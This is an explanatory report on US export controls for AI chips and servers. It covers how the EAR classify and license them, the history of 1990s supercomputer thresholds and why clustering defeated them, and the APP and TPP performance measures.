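# Export controls on AI hardware: extending supercomputer controls to the chips that train AI

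## How the United States controls exports of computers, and why AI hardware became a target

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States passed its first peacetime export control law in 1949, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and it has required licenses for exports of powerful computers for decades. In October 2022 it began requiring them for the chips and servers that companies use to train advanced artificial intelligence. It has changed those rules many times since, most recently on November 19, 2026.

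The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods that have both civil and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). At their center is the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in ten categories, often with a numerical threshold: a machine above a certain performance needs a license and a machine below it does not. The AI controls work the same way. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives their purpose as keeping certain foreign actors from training and running models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. (It uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier rules had "AI". An executive order changed the vocabulary; the chips are the same.)

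### One server, step by step

Suppose a distributor in California wants to sell a server containing eight of Nvidia's data-center chips to a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Malaysia.

The distributor first has to classify the server. Every entry on the list has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first character gives the category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter after it gives the kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology, meaning know-how. An advanced AI chip on its own falls under 3A090, and a computer containing such chips falls under 4A090. Some servers with encryption functions belong in Category 5 instead, under entries ending in ".z" that apply the AI controls to them.

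The entry then lists its reasons for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognizes fourteen, including missile technology, anti-terrorism and short supply, and each applies to a set of countries. The important one for this server is regional stability, a broad foreign-policy category. Most items in that category follow a chart with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An item marked "RS Column 1" needs a license for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, under eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*. But AI chips and servers have their own list of destinations in the same section.

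That list draws on the EAR's country groups, which *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sets out. AI hardware needs a license for countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). China is in all three. Malaysia is in none, but the November 2026 rule added it by name, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that hardware sent there will be diverted to a destination or user that the rules do not allow. The distributor therefore needs a license. It would not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent were headquartered in the United States and the distributor filed certain reports.

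The distributor may still qualify for a license exception, a standing permission to ship an item without the license it would otherwise need, under stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* lists these exceptions, including one for replacement parts. Few cover advanced AI hardware. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) clarified that companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country could receive this hardware only under a short list of exceptions, wherever the companies were located. Two of those exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized, existed specifically for this hardware.

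If no exception fits, the distributor applies for a license and describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under every licensing policy that applies, so a server controlled for two reasons must pass review for both. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. Case-by-case review has no default outcome. Changing from one standard to the other can open or close a market even if the list of controlled items stays the same. BIS made such a change for certain chips bound for China and Macau in January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

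### How control follows the hardware abroad

The United States keeps jurisdiction over the server after it reaches Malaysia. The EAR distinguish exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) aligned their definitions with those in the arms rules. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so the Malaysian company may need US permission to sell its server to a buyer in Thailand. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as a sale to another firm in Kuala Lumpur.

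Under US export rules, sharing knowledge inside the country can count as an export. *When Is an Export Not an Export*, a training guide, explains that an American company makes a "deemed export" if it shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own California office. The export is treated as going to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is a side issue for chip controls, but it would be the main issue for controls on algorithms, since much of what would need controlling is people's knowledge.

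Unlike the steps above, which start from the item and its destination, end-user and end-use controls start from the customer or the purpose. They can cover goods that no entry on the list describes, so lawyers call them catch-all controls. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that need special permission to receive American goods, including Huawei and China's National Supercomputing Centers. The November 2026 rule added an end-use control on remote access, the renting of chips over a network. If the California distributor knows that the Malaysian data center will supply a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China, it needs a license for that reason, wherever the data center is. If the data center takes on the Chinese customer a year later, its owner or operator must get the license.

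The foreign direct product rule covers chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but most are made in Taiwan, and many ship directly from Asia to the customer. The rule treats a foreign-made item as subject to the EAR when its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory outside China does. The version for advanced computing applies to shipments to any country. The November rule kept that worldwide scope while repealing most of the January 2025 framework that had put it in writing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls this a major development.

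The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2026) attributes the act's overseas reach to the catch-all controls and the foreign direct product rule. Without them, BIS could control only what leaves the United States, which is a small part of the relevant chip trade.

### What AI needs from a chip

In these controls, an operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. How much work it takes depends on the number format, meaning how many bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses to hold each number. More bits let the chip store a number more precisely. The table shows how four formats store π, which begins 3.14159265. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows each use one common layout.

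| Format | Possible bit patterns | Nearest value to π |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 18 billion billion | 3.141592653589793 |
| 16-bit | 65,536 | 3.140625 |
| 8-bit | 256 | 3.25 |
| 4-bit | 16 | 3 |

A simulation of a nuclear explosion or of next week's weather needs the format in the first row, because each step builds on the one before and rounding errors accumulate. Neural networks tolerate far more error. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a model's billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, and slight imprecision in each change tends to cancel out. Developers therefore train largely in 16-bit and 8-bit formats and often run finished models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Shorter numbers allow much faster computation because their circuits are smaller, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip, and because each number takes less time to fetch from memory.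 A measure built for scientific supercomputers can therefore be a very poor guide to an AI chip's performance.

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. The six comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way to a prediction, and in about four more operations when the system works out how to correct its error. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text thus takes

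6 × 1,000,000,000 × 20,000,000,000 = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second might sustain 40 percent of that. At that rate, it would finish a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in about three and a half days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chip nearly 8,000 years, or 25,000 such chips about four months.

That last figure is why AI developers need so many chips, and why they pay for more than arithmetic speed. Typically, each chip works on its own share of the data, and after every step the chips must combine their corrections to the model before any can continue, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Memory is the other constraint, especially in inference, the running of a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit format takes up 140 gigabytes, and the hardware must read essentially all of it to produce one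 token for one user. Memory that delivers 3.5 trillion bytes a second needs 40 milliseconds for that, however fast the arithmetic. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. A control on AI hardware can target arithmetic speed, memory, links or the number of chips.

### Why hardware and not algorithms

When Congress passed the 2018 act, nobody had settled which part of AI, if any, the government should control. Section 1758 of the act authorizes Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Before identifying such a technology, officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. Commerce must then at least require a license for exports of the technology to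 countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, and China is one of those countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published that November, asked for public comment on which emerging technologies to control but imposed no controls itself. It listed fourteen broad fields, including hypersonics, brain-computer interfaces and AI. Of the eleven examples under AI, nine were areas of software and research, such as neural networks, computer vision and planning, and the last two were cloud technology and "AI chipsets". Another field, microprocessors, included "stacked memory on chip", which roughly describes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that BIS would restrict six years later. The notice drew 245 comments, many from companies and researchers who feared that controls would impede the exchange of ideas, make recruitment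 harder and send business to foreign competitors.

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), three researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, turned such worries into a general argument in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*. They held that a control works only if the country imposing it, alone or with willing allies, has enough of the market for its refusal to sell to do harm. The item must also be practical to control, which is more likely when it is tangible, large and shipped through only a few ports. Most of AI fails both tests. An algorithm fits on a thumb drive or can be sent over any internet connection, and controls on encryption software had already failed for that reason. Controlling know-how means controlling people, and by their account more than half of the top AI talent in the United States was foreign, with the largest group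 from China. A policy that drove those researchers out would strengthen the rival.

They also pointed to costs, but their evidence for these is weaker. Their main example is the American share of the world market for satellite components, which fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. They attribute the fall in part to a 1999 law that put satellites on the munitions list, but most of it must have come before the law could have had much effect. Their figure for encryption, hundreds of millions of dollars in sales lost to foreign competitors during the 1990s, supports their argument better.

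Leung and colleagues made one exception for the equipment and expertise used to design and produce AI processors, where a few democracies still had an edge and could plausibly make a control work. The same reasoning extends to the chips themselves. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them. A chip that is training a model in Texas is not available to anyone in Beijing, whereas an algorithm can be copied and used in both places. Chips also have few suppliers. TSMC fabricates most of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies have made nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even so, controls on chips may not succeed. Computers are physical objects too, and the 1990s controls on them still failed in important ways.

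Other analysts of the time also favored controlling hardware, but focused more on the machines that make chips than on the chips themselves. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 paper by Carrick Flynn for a Georgetown University research center, compared software, algorithms, data sets, chips and chipmaking equipment, and found that the equipment was likely to be a highly effective point of control. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, from a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion after observing that growth in computing power partly drives progress in AI. Controls on equipment alone do little for years because the target country can still buy finished chips from Taiwan, while controls on finished chips alone give it a strong reason to build its own factories with equipment it can still buy. The United States restricted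 both chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

Before then, the United States did little to restrict exports of AI chips. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of government powers that GovAI published in March 2021, ranked ten tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security reasons. It put export controls third, behind research funding and limits on foreign investment. Among the chips useful for AI, it found the strictest controls on field-programmable gate arrays, which customers can reconfigure after purchase, and moderate ones on ordinary processors. Graphics processors (GPUs), which did most of the world's AI training, faced only minimal controls. It was unclear how the controls applied to chips designed solely for AI, because the list had entries for "neural network integrated circuits" and "neural computers" but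 nobody could say with confidence which products these covered.

The survey made no recommendations, and its chapter on export controls does not discuss 4A003, the existing entry for high-performance computers. It therefore does not raise the idea of extending the supercomputer controls to AI, although the two already overlapped. A GPU that could be exported almost anywhere on its own might, in sufficient numbers, make up a computer that needed a license. But 4A003 counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which left out most of what made the machine useful for AI. When BIS acted, nineteen months after the survey, it kept 4A003 and added 3A090 and 4A090, with a threshold that also counted low-precision arithmetic.

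## What the supercomputer controls of the 1990s did and where they failed

The United States used performance thresholds to control supercomputer exports long before it applied them to AI chips, and their record is evidence of how well the method works. In 1992 an exporter needed a license for any computer rated above 195 on the official scale. By 2002 the threshold for China and Russia was 190,000, and Defense Department officials said that the market had driven the choice. Some of the problems were specific to the computers of that time, but others could recur with AI chips.

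### From a list of machines to a number

During the Cold War the United States coordinated its export controls with its allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members, who came to include Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris from 1949 to agree on goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. Members could block one another's exports, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress.

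The controls worked well for supercomputers because only a few existed and American firms made almost all of them. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired a Western supercomputer and put it to use.

Two changes in the 1980s made computer exports harder to control. Manufacturers around the world sold personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up trying to control models such as the IBM PC-XT. Japanese companies also began to build supercomputers, so an American refusal to sell was no longer enough to keep one from a buyer. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales to other countries. For seven years their agreement covered about ten of the fastest machines by name. A new model came under control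 if it could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) a second. Buyers might have to accept safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance or software that recorded what the computer did. The terms were unpublished, and manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, which the United States wrote into its regulations the next year. MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, is the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a measure CoCom had adopted in 1990. CTP estimates a computer's peak speed from its design and adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles. Unlike a list of names, a threshold covers machines that nobody has built yet, but it goes out of date. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common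 Ground* (1991) already argued that progress in ordinary computing had made fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete.

The threshold was first raised in 1994. The Clinton administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS to promote exports, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500. CoCom dissolved the same year, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, keeps a common control list but leaves licensing decisions to each member.

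### Where a threshold can work

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned Goodman and colleagues to work out where to set the next threshold. They began with three premises on which any such control depends: some important national security problems require a powerful computer, some country of concern has the scientific and military ability to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. A control has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and no effect if the third is.

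They derived a range for the threshold from these premises. The bottom is the performance of the best computers whose spread governments and companies cannot realistically stop, because the machines are too small, too numerous or sold through too many channels. They put this at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The top is the performance needed by the least demanding important military use above the bottom. They found a group of weapons research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore have been both enforceable and useful in 1995.

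Goodman and colleagues expected the uncontrollable level, the bottom of the range, to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Once that level passes what a military use needs, no threshold can keep that use from foreign buyers. A threshold below the uncontrollable level burdens sellers without stopping buyers, and one above it permits the machines that the use requires. The top of the range then moves up to what the next most demanding use needs. On their figures, controls would stop working for the research group by about 1997 and for the operational group by about 2000. If no important use is left above the uncontrollable level, there is no valid threshold, and they wrote that the viability of the whole regime would then be in question. They suspected that most national security uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines,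 or soon would be. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22 fighter, which was designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray.

The study's evidence was weaker than its reasoning, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal programs for Congress. It found no empirical support for the study's claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were loose, putting the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess which foreign countries could put such computers to military use, though it had been assigned to. Its principal author told GAO that the government had not collected the data.

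GAO and Commerce also disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO looked at foreign suppliers and found little competition, since American firms dominated the market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and China, India and Russia's own machines reached perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. Commerce called this a Cold War way of thinking and argued that the computers would spread anyway because world markets were permeable. Neither side had measured how many American machines were getting past the controls. Still, the study's forecast held up. By August 2000, the government expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months.

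### Four tiers and a rising threshold

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, by criteria such as their weapons programs, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. It then used the study's figures to set the thresholds. The 28 countries of tier 1, mainly in Western Europe, needed no license. The 106 in tier 2, including South Korea and most of Latin America, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The seven in tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, were under a near-total embargo. The difficult cases were the 50 countries of tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Civilian buyers in these countries needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS, and military or weapons-related buyers needed one above 2,000. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 for military buyers when their own study classed computers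 of twice that power as uncontrollable.

Commerce approved 395 licenses in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, even as exports of high-performance computers grew about elevenfold. The threshold kept changing after that. The table gives its level for the countries that became tier 3, omitting a brief period at 20,000 in 2000.

| Year | License needed above (MTOPS) | What drove the level |
|---|---|---|
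| 1992 | 195 | New measure agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Export promotion, limited by Japan's objection to 2,000 |
| 1996 | 2,000 (military), 7,000 (civilian) | Stanford estimate of what was uncontrollable |
| 1999 | 6,500 (military), 12,300 (civilian) | Rapid change in the industry; a follow-up Stanford study |
| 2000 | 28,000 (all buyers) | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 expected within months |
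| 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton's view that no meaningful standard was left |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected within months |

The increase from 195 to 190,000 is a factor of 974, or just under ten doublings in ten years. The civilian threshold doubled about every 28 months between January 1996 and August 2000, and then about every six months until January 2002.

Faster chips explain only part of that last increase. The eight-processor machine behind the 2000 threshold averaged 3,250 MTOPS per processor, and the 32-processor server behind the 2002 threshold about 5,900. Each processor was less than twice as fast, but the machine had four times as many. The threshold now rose with the number of ordinary processors a manufacturer could put in one box.

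### Sarov, Changsha and the limits of checking

The tier 3 rules depended on the exporter knowing whether a buyer was civilian or military, and exports soon reached military buyers. In one case, the weapons laboratory at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, obtained IBM computers after Washington had refused several requests for computers for Russian nuclear work. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 machines, and GAO counts 17. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia moved them to a new commercial computing center, also in Sarov.

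In the other case, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a license in 1997 to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese army weapons research facility. The computer went back to the United States that November. Investigators could at least identify a large computer from a known maker and demand its return.

Congress, worried about such sales, added controls in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery. Before raising a threshold, the president had to send Congress a report that said whether other countries could supply computers of that power,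 listed all the computers' potential military uses, and assessed what those uses would mean for national security.

Inspectors who checked a computer after delivery could confirm that it was where it was supposed to be, but this did not show what it was computing. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and the inspectors had no computer training. Properly examining a machine's internal records was possible but costly and intrusive. China allowed no checks until 1998, and afterwards it decided when they took place. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, though some were for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled.

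A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox took up the issue in 1998. Its chapter *High Performance Computers* concluded that China had been using supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. An Energy Department study from June 1998 judged that supercomputers could help China's weapons program more than any other country's, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because it had so much test experience, and a country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. The same export threshold therefore provided very different amounts of protection depending on the tier 3 country.

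### Why controlling single machines stopped working

The controls applied to individual computers, but by the late 1990s a buyer could connect many computers that needed no license into a cluster and have them work on parts of one problem. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (December 2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Four months earlier, the president had raised the tier 3 threshold to 28,000 MTOPS.

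According to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, connecting computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, the necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. An Indian facility on the Entity List openly advertised its own cluster design.

The cluster was an imperfect substitute. Livermore estimated that it performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel supercomputers, and its owner had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software would automate. Some problems do not divide into parts that separate machines can solve at the same time, and some battlefield uses cannot wait for the results to be combined. A control on single machines could still do some good in these cases. But nobody had listed which military problems these were, and the president's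 own report mentioned only that a small number existed.

GAO also criticized MTOPS because it largely ignored memory, internal data paths and the connections between machines. None of the replacements that Commerce's advisers had considered, such as counting processors or using a standard benchmark, would have solved the clustering problem. GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts on alternatives, and that Defense work out what countermeasures the United States needed against militaries that now had more computing power.

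Commerce and Defense generally accepted the findings about clusters and MTOPS but rejected both recommendations. They said the government was already studying these questions, and Commerce added that the best countermeasure was to keep the American military supplied with good computers. GAO asked for documents on the studies but received none. The Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories, agreed with GAO about the panel.

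GAO also criticized the official reasons for raising the thresholds. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, while the study it relied on listed 172 at or below the new level. The report did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

The January 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS had an even weaker basis. The administration told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. That claim came from the industry, whose lobbying group had asked for the change. GAO contacted all ten companies for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) and found only one that made such a server. The existing controls were also blocking little trade. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15.

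By then almost every important use, in the terms of the Stanford test, also fell below the threshold, and most fell far below it. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. A 2001 government study had found that 10,000 MTOPS would already help China's nuclear weapons designers significantly.

Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded gaps in the justification but argued that they did not matter, since clusters had made high-performance computers uncontrollable. GAO answered by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine. That conclusion is somewhat at odds with GAO's own 2000 report. Both points can be true, though, because clusters had made the control easier to evade, but removing it still saved China and Russia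 the work of building them. In January 2003 the government also lifted controls on most exports of general-purpose processors, which people used to build clusters. The threshold stayed at 190,000 until 2006, when Adjusted Peak Performance replaced CTP.

### How far the precedent applies to AI chips

Clustering defeated the old controls because buyers could link ordinary computers that each fell below the control threshold. To control those computers, Commerce would have had to set the threshold low enough to cover office computers, a limit no government could have enforced. GAO's experts also considered controlling the networking equipment that linked the machines, but found that it was inexpensive and made around the world.

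AI chips are different in both respects. Few companies can make them, and most go to data centers, so a government can lower the threshold without requiring licenses for laptops, as the United States has done. After the first AI chip controls in 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, modified versions of its best chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the United States changed the limits to cover them. The links between chips are also harder to replace, because training needs specialized connections much faster than an office network.

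Buyers can still make up for weaker chips with more of them. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a reassessment of CoCom published in September 2025, describes how Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have invested in linking chips that comply with the rules. It quotes an expert's estimate that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s, Nvidia's unrestricted version. That is about the same loss as Livermore found in the clusters of 2000, but the extra units are now expensive and in limited supply. The controls would lose some of this advantage if Chinese factories could produce good AI chips in large numbers, because the uncontrollable level would then rise as it did in the 1990s. Consumer products raise it too. China's state-run Academy of Engineering Physics, which the United States had blacklisted, acquired Nvidia gaming chips of a kind sold openly on the shopping site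 Taobao.

The wider history of CoCom gives less reason for confidence. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Soviet Union obtained much of the restricted technology it wanted through theft, front companies and willing Western sellers. The Pentagon calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The biggest obstacle for the Soviets was their own economy, in which factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to adopt anything new. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing technology. The article also suggests that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, but its evidence is mostly individual successes, such as the AI company DeepSeek, and the opinions of people in the industry. This evidence shows that Chinese companies have adapted, but not how much faster they would have moved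 with unlimited chips.

Its comparison of the alliances is more convincing. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, and the members still quarreled over the controls. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also took effect for all members at once, whereas the United States now negotiates with each government separately. When it announced controls before its partners did, Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines.

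## Choosing what to measure in a chip

In 2022 the United States could not control AI hardware in the simplest way, by lowering its existing numerical threshold for powerful computers in entry 4A003 of the control list, because the threshold's measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. By that measure, an eight-chip server built on Nvidia's B300, one of the most powerful AI chips on the market, scores less than a tenth as much as one built on the A100 from 2020.

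### Why the computer entry could not be reused

Entry 4A003 uses Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which replaced the CTP measure in April 2006. To calculate it, an exporter takes the peak rate at which each processor in the computer adds and multiplies 64-bit floating-point numbers, multiplies that rate by a weight, and adds up the results:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + ... + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the rate in trillions of operations a second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. The total is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A processor that cannot handle 64-bit floating-point numbers has a rate of zero, however fast it is with shorter ones.

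APP deliberately left out shorter numbers. CTP had given them less weight, multiplying each rate by 1/3 + L/96, where L is the length of the number in bits, so a 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one. But by the early 2000s, even cheap processors had special circuits for short numbers, mostly to handle sound and video. In the rule that introduced APP, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that counting this arithmetic overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. CTP also failed to distinguish those computers from the vector supercomputers that mattered most to national security.

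This reasoning was sound for weapons simulation, but it became a poor guide once neural networks made short-number arithmetic the most valuable thing a chip could do. APP does not count an A100's 16-bit arithmetic at all, though under the old CTP discount it would have counted for eight times as much as the chip's 64-bit arithmetic.

BIS chose the two weights after comparing how vector and other machines performed on real applications and on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of equations. It called 0.3 a rough approximation. It also considered other measures, from counting processors to including the speed of memory and of the links between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. APP is easy to check. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains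 the calculation to exporters, and Intel publishes the APP of its processors.

The limit in 4A003 started at 0.75 WT and is now 70 WT. The last increase, from 29 WT, took effect on March 14, 2023, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement raised the limit because of database servers, not AI. Manufacturers were selling servers with 32 processor sockets to run databases for banks, hospitals and fraud investigators, and the newest processors would have pushed those machines over the old limit. The members wanted to leave room for a few years' growth.

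Calculating the APP of an AI server requires choosing a processing rate and a weight. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists two 64-bit rates: 9.7 trillion operations a second for the ordinary cores and 19.5 trillion for the tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. The technical note to the 2006 rule requires the highest rate theoretically possible, so the second figure applies. The weight is less clear because the note does not mention GPUs. A vector processor must have registers, the slots for the numbers it is working on, that hold at least 64 elements each. Nvidia's GPUs work in groups of 32, which suggests a weight of 0.3, but the table gives results for both weights. The eight chips in a server count together because Nvidia's high-speed links join them, whereas the note excludes processors joined by ordinary networks. For an A100 server, the APP is 8 ×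 19.5 × 0.3 = 46.8 WT.

The B200 and B300 rates come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. The rate for Rubin, the next generation, comes from Nvidia's preliminary specifications.

| Chip (eight per server) | 64-bit rate per chip, trillions a second | APP with weight 0.3 | APP with weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 47 WT | 140 WT |
| H100 | 67 | 161 WT | 482 WT |
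| B200 | 40 | 96 WT | 288 WT |
| B300 | 1.39 | 3.3 WT | 10 WT |
| Rubin | 33 | 79 WT | 238 WT |

With the lower weight, the A100 server was above the limit until March 2023 and has been below it since. The B300 server is far below 70 WT with either weight. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that 64-bit cores and tensor cores compete for space on a chip. In the B300, Nvidia gave up most 64-bit capacity to make room for tensor cores.

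Lowering the limit would not have solved the problem. Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server, the DGX B300, uses Intel Xeon 6776P processors to manage the AI chips. A pair of these processors scores nearly 3 WT, by a rough calculation from their core count and clock speed. An ordinary two-processor business server therefore scores almost as much as eight B300s, so a limit low enough to cover the AI chips would also cover many business servers.

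The score rose again with Rubin, in which Nvidia restored much of the 64-bit arithmetic. An eight-chip Rubin server scores 79 WT, just over the limit. Nvidia also advertises 200 trillion 64-bit operations a second by emulation, in which software builds each 64-bit result from many operations on shorter numbers. If that figure counted, the server would score 480 WT. An AI server's APP therefore depends largely on whether the chipmaker also wants to sell to scientific laboratories.

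The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept 4A003, its existing entry for computers, alongside the new AI entries. One commenter complained that exporters to China now faced two different limits, with no guidance on which applied. BIS (2023) replied that adjusted peak performance (APP), the measure used in 4A003, adds up performance across many chips, while the new entries are based on the performance of a single chip. A machine can exceed both limits, and BIS added a paragraph to 4A003 for computers that also meet the AI thresholds.

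### Total Processing Performance

Entry 3A090, for AI chips, dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its first measure multiplied operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. Companies objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and that reprogrammable chips have no inherent calculating speed. BIS thought about publishing a guide, then decided to simplify the calculation. In October 2023 it adopted Total Processing Performance (TPP):

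TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. An exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, using the highest speed the manufacturer claims. If the chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one with the highest TPP.

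An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The table gives the same calculation for three other chips, along with a second measure, performance density. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit under the 2023 limits.

| Chip | Speed in the highest-scoring format, trillions a second | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
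| A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | up to 1,716 | at least 31 |

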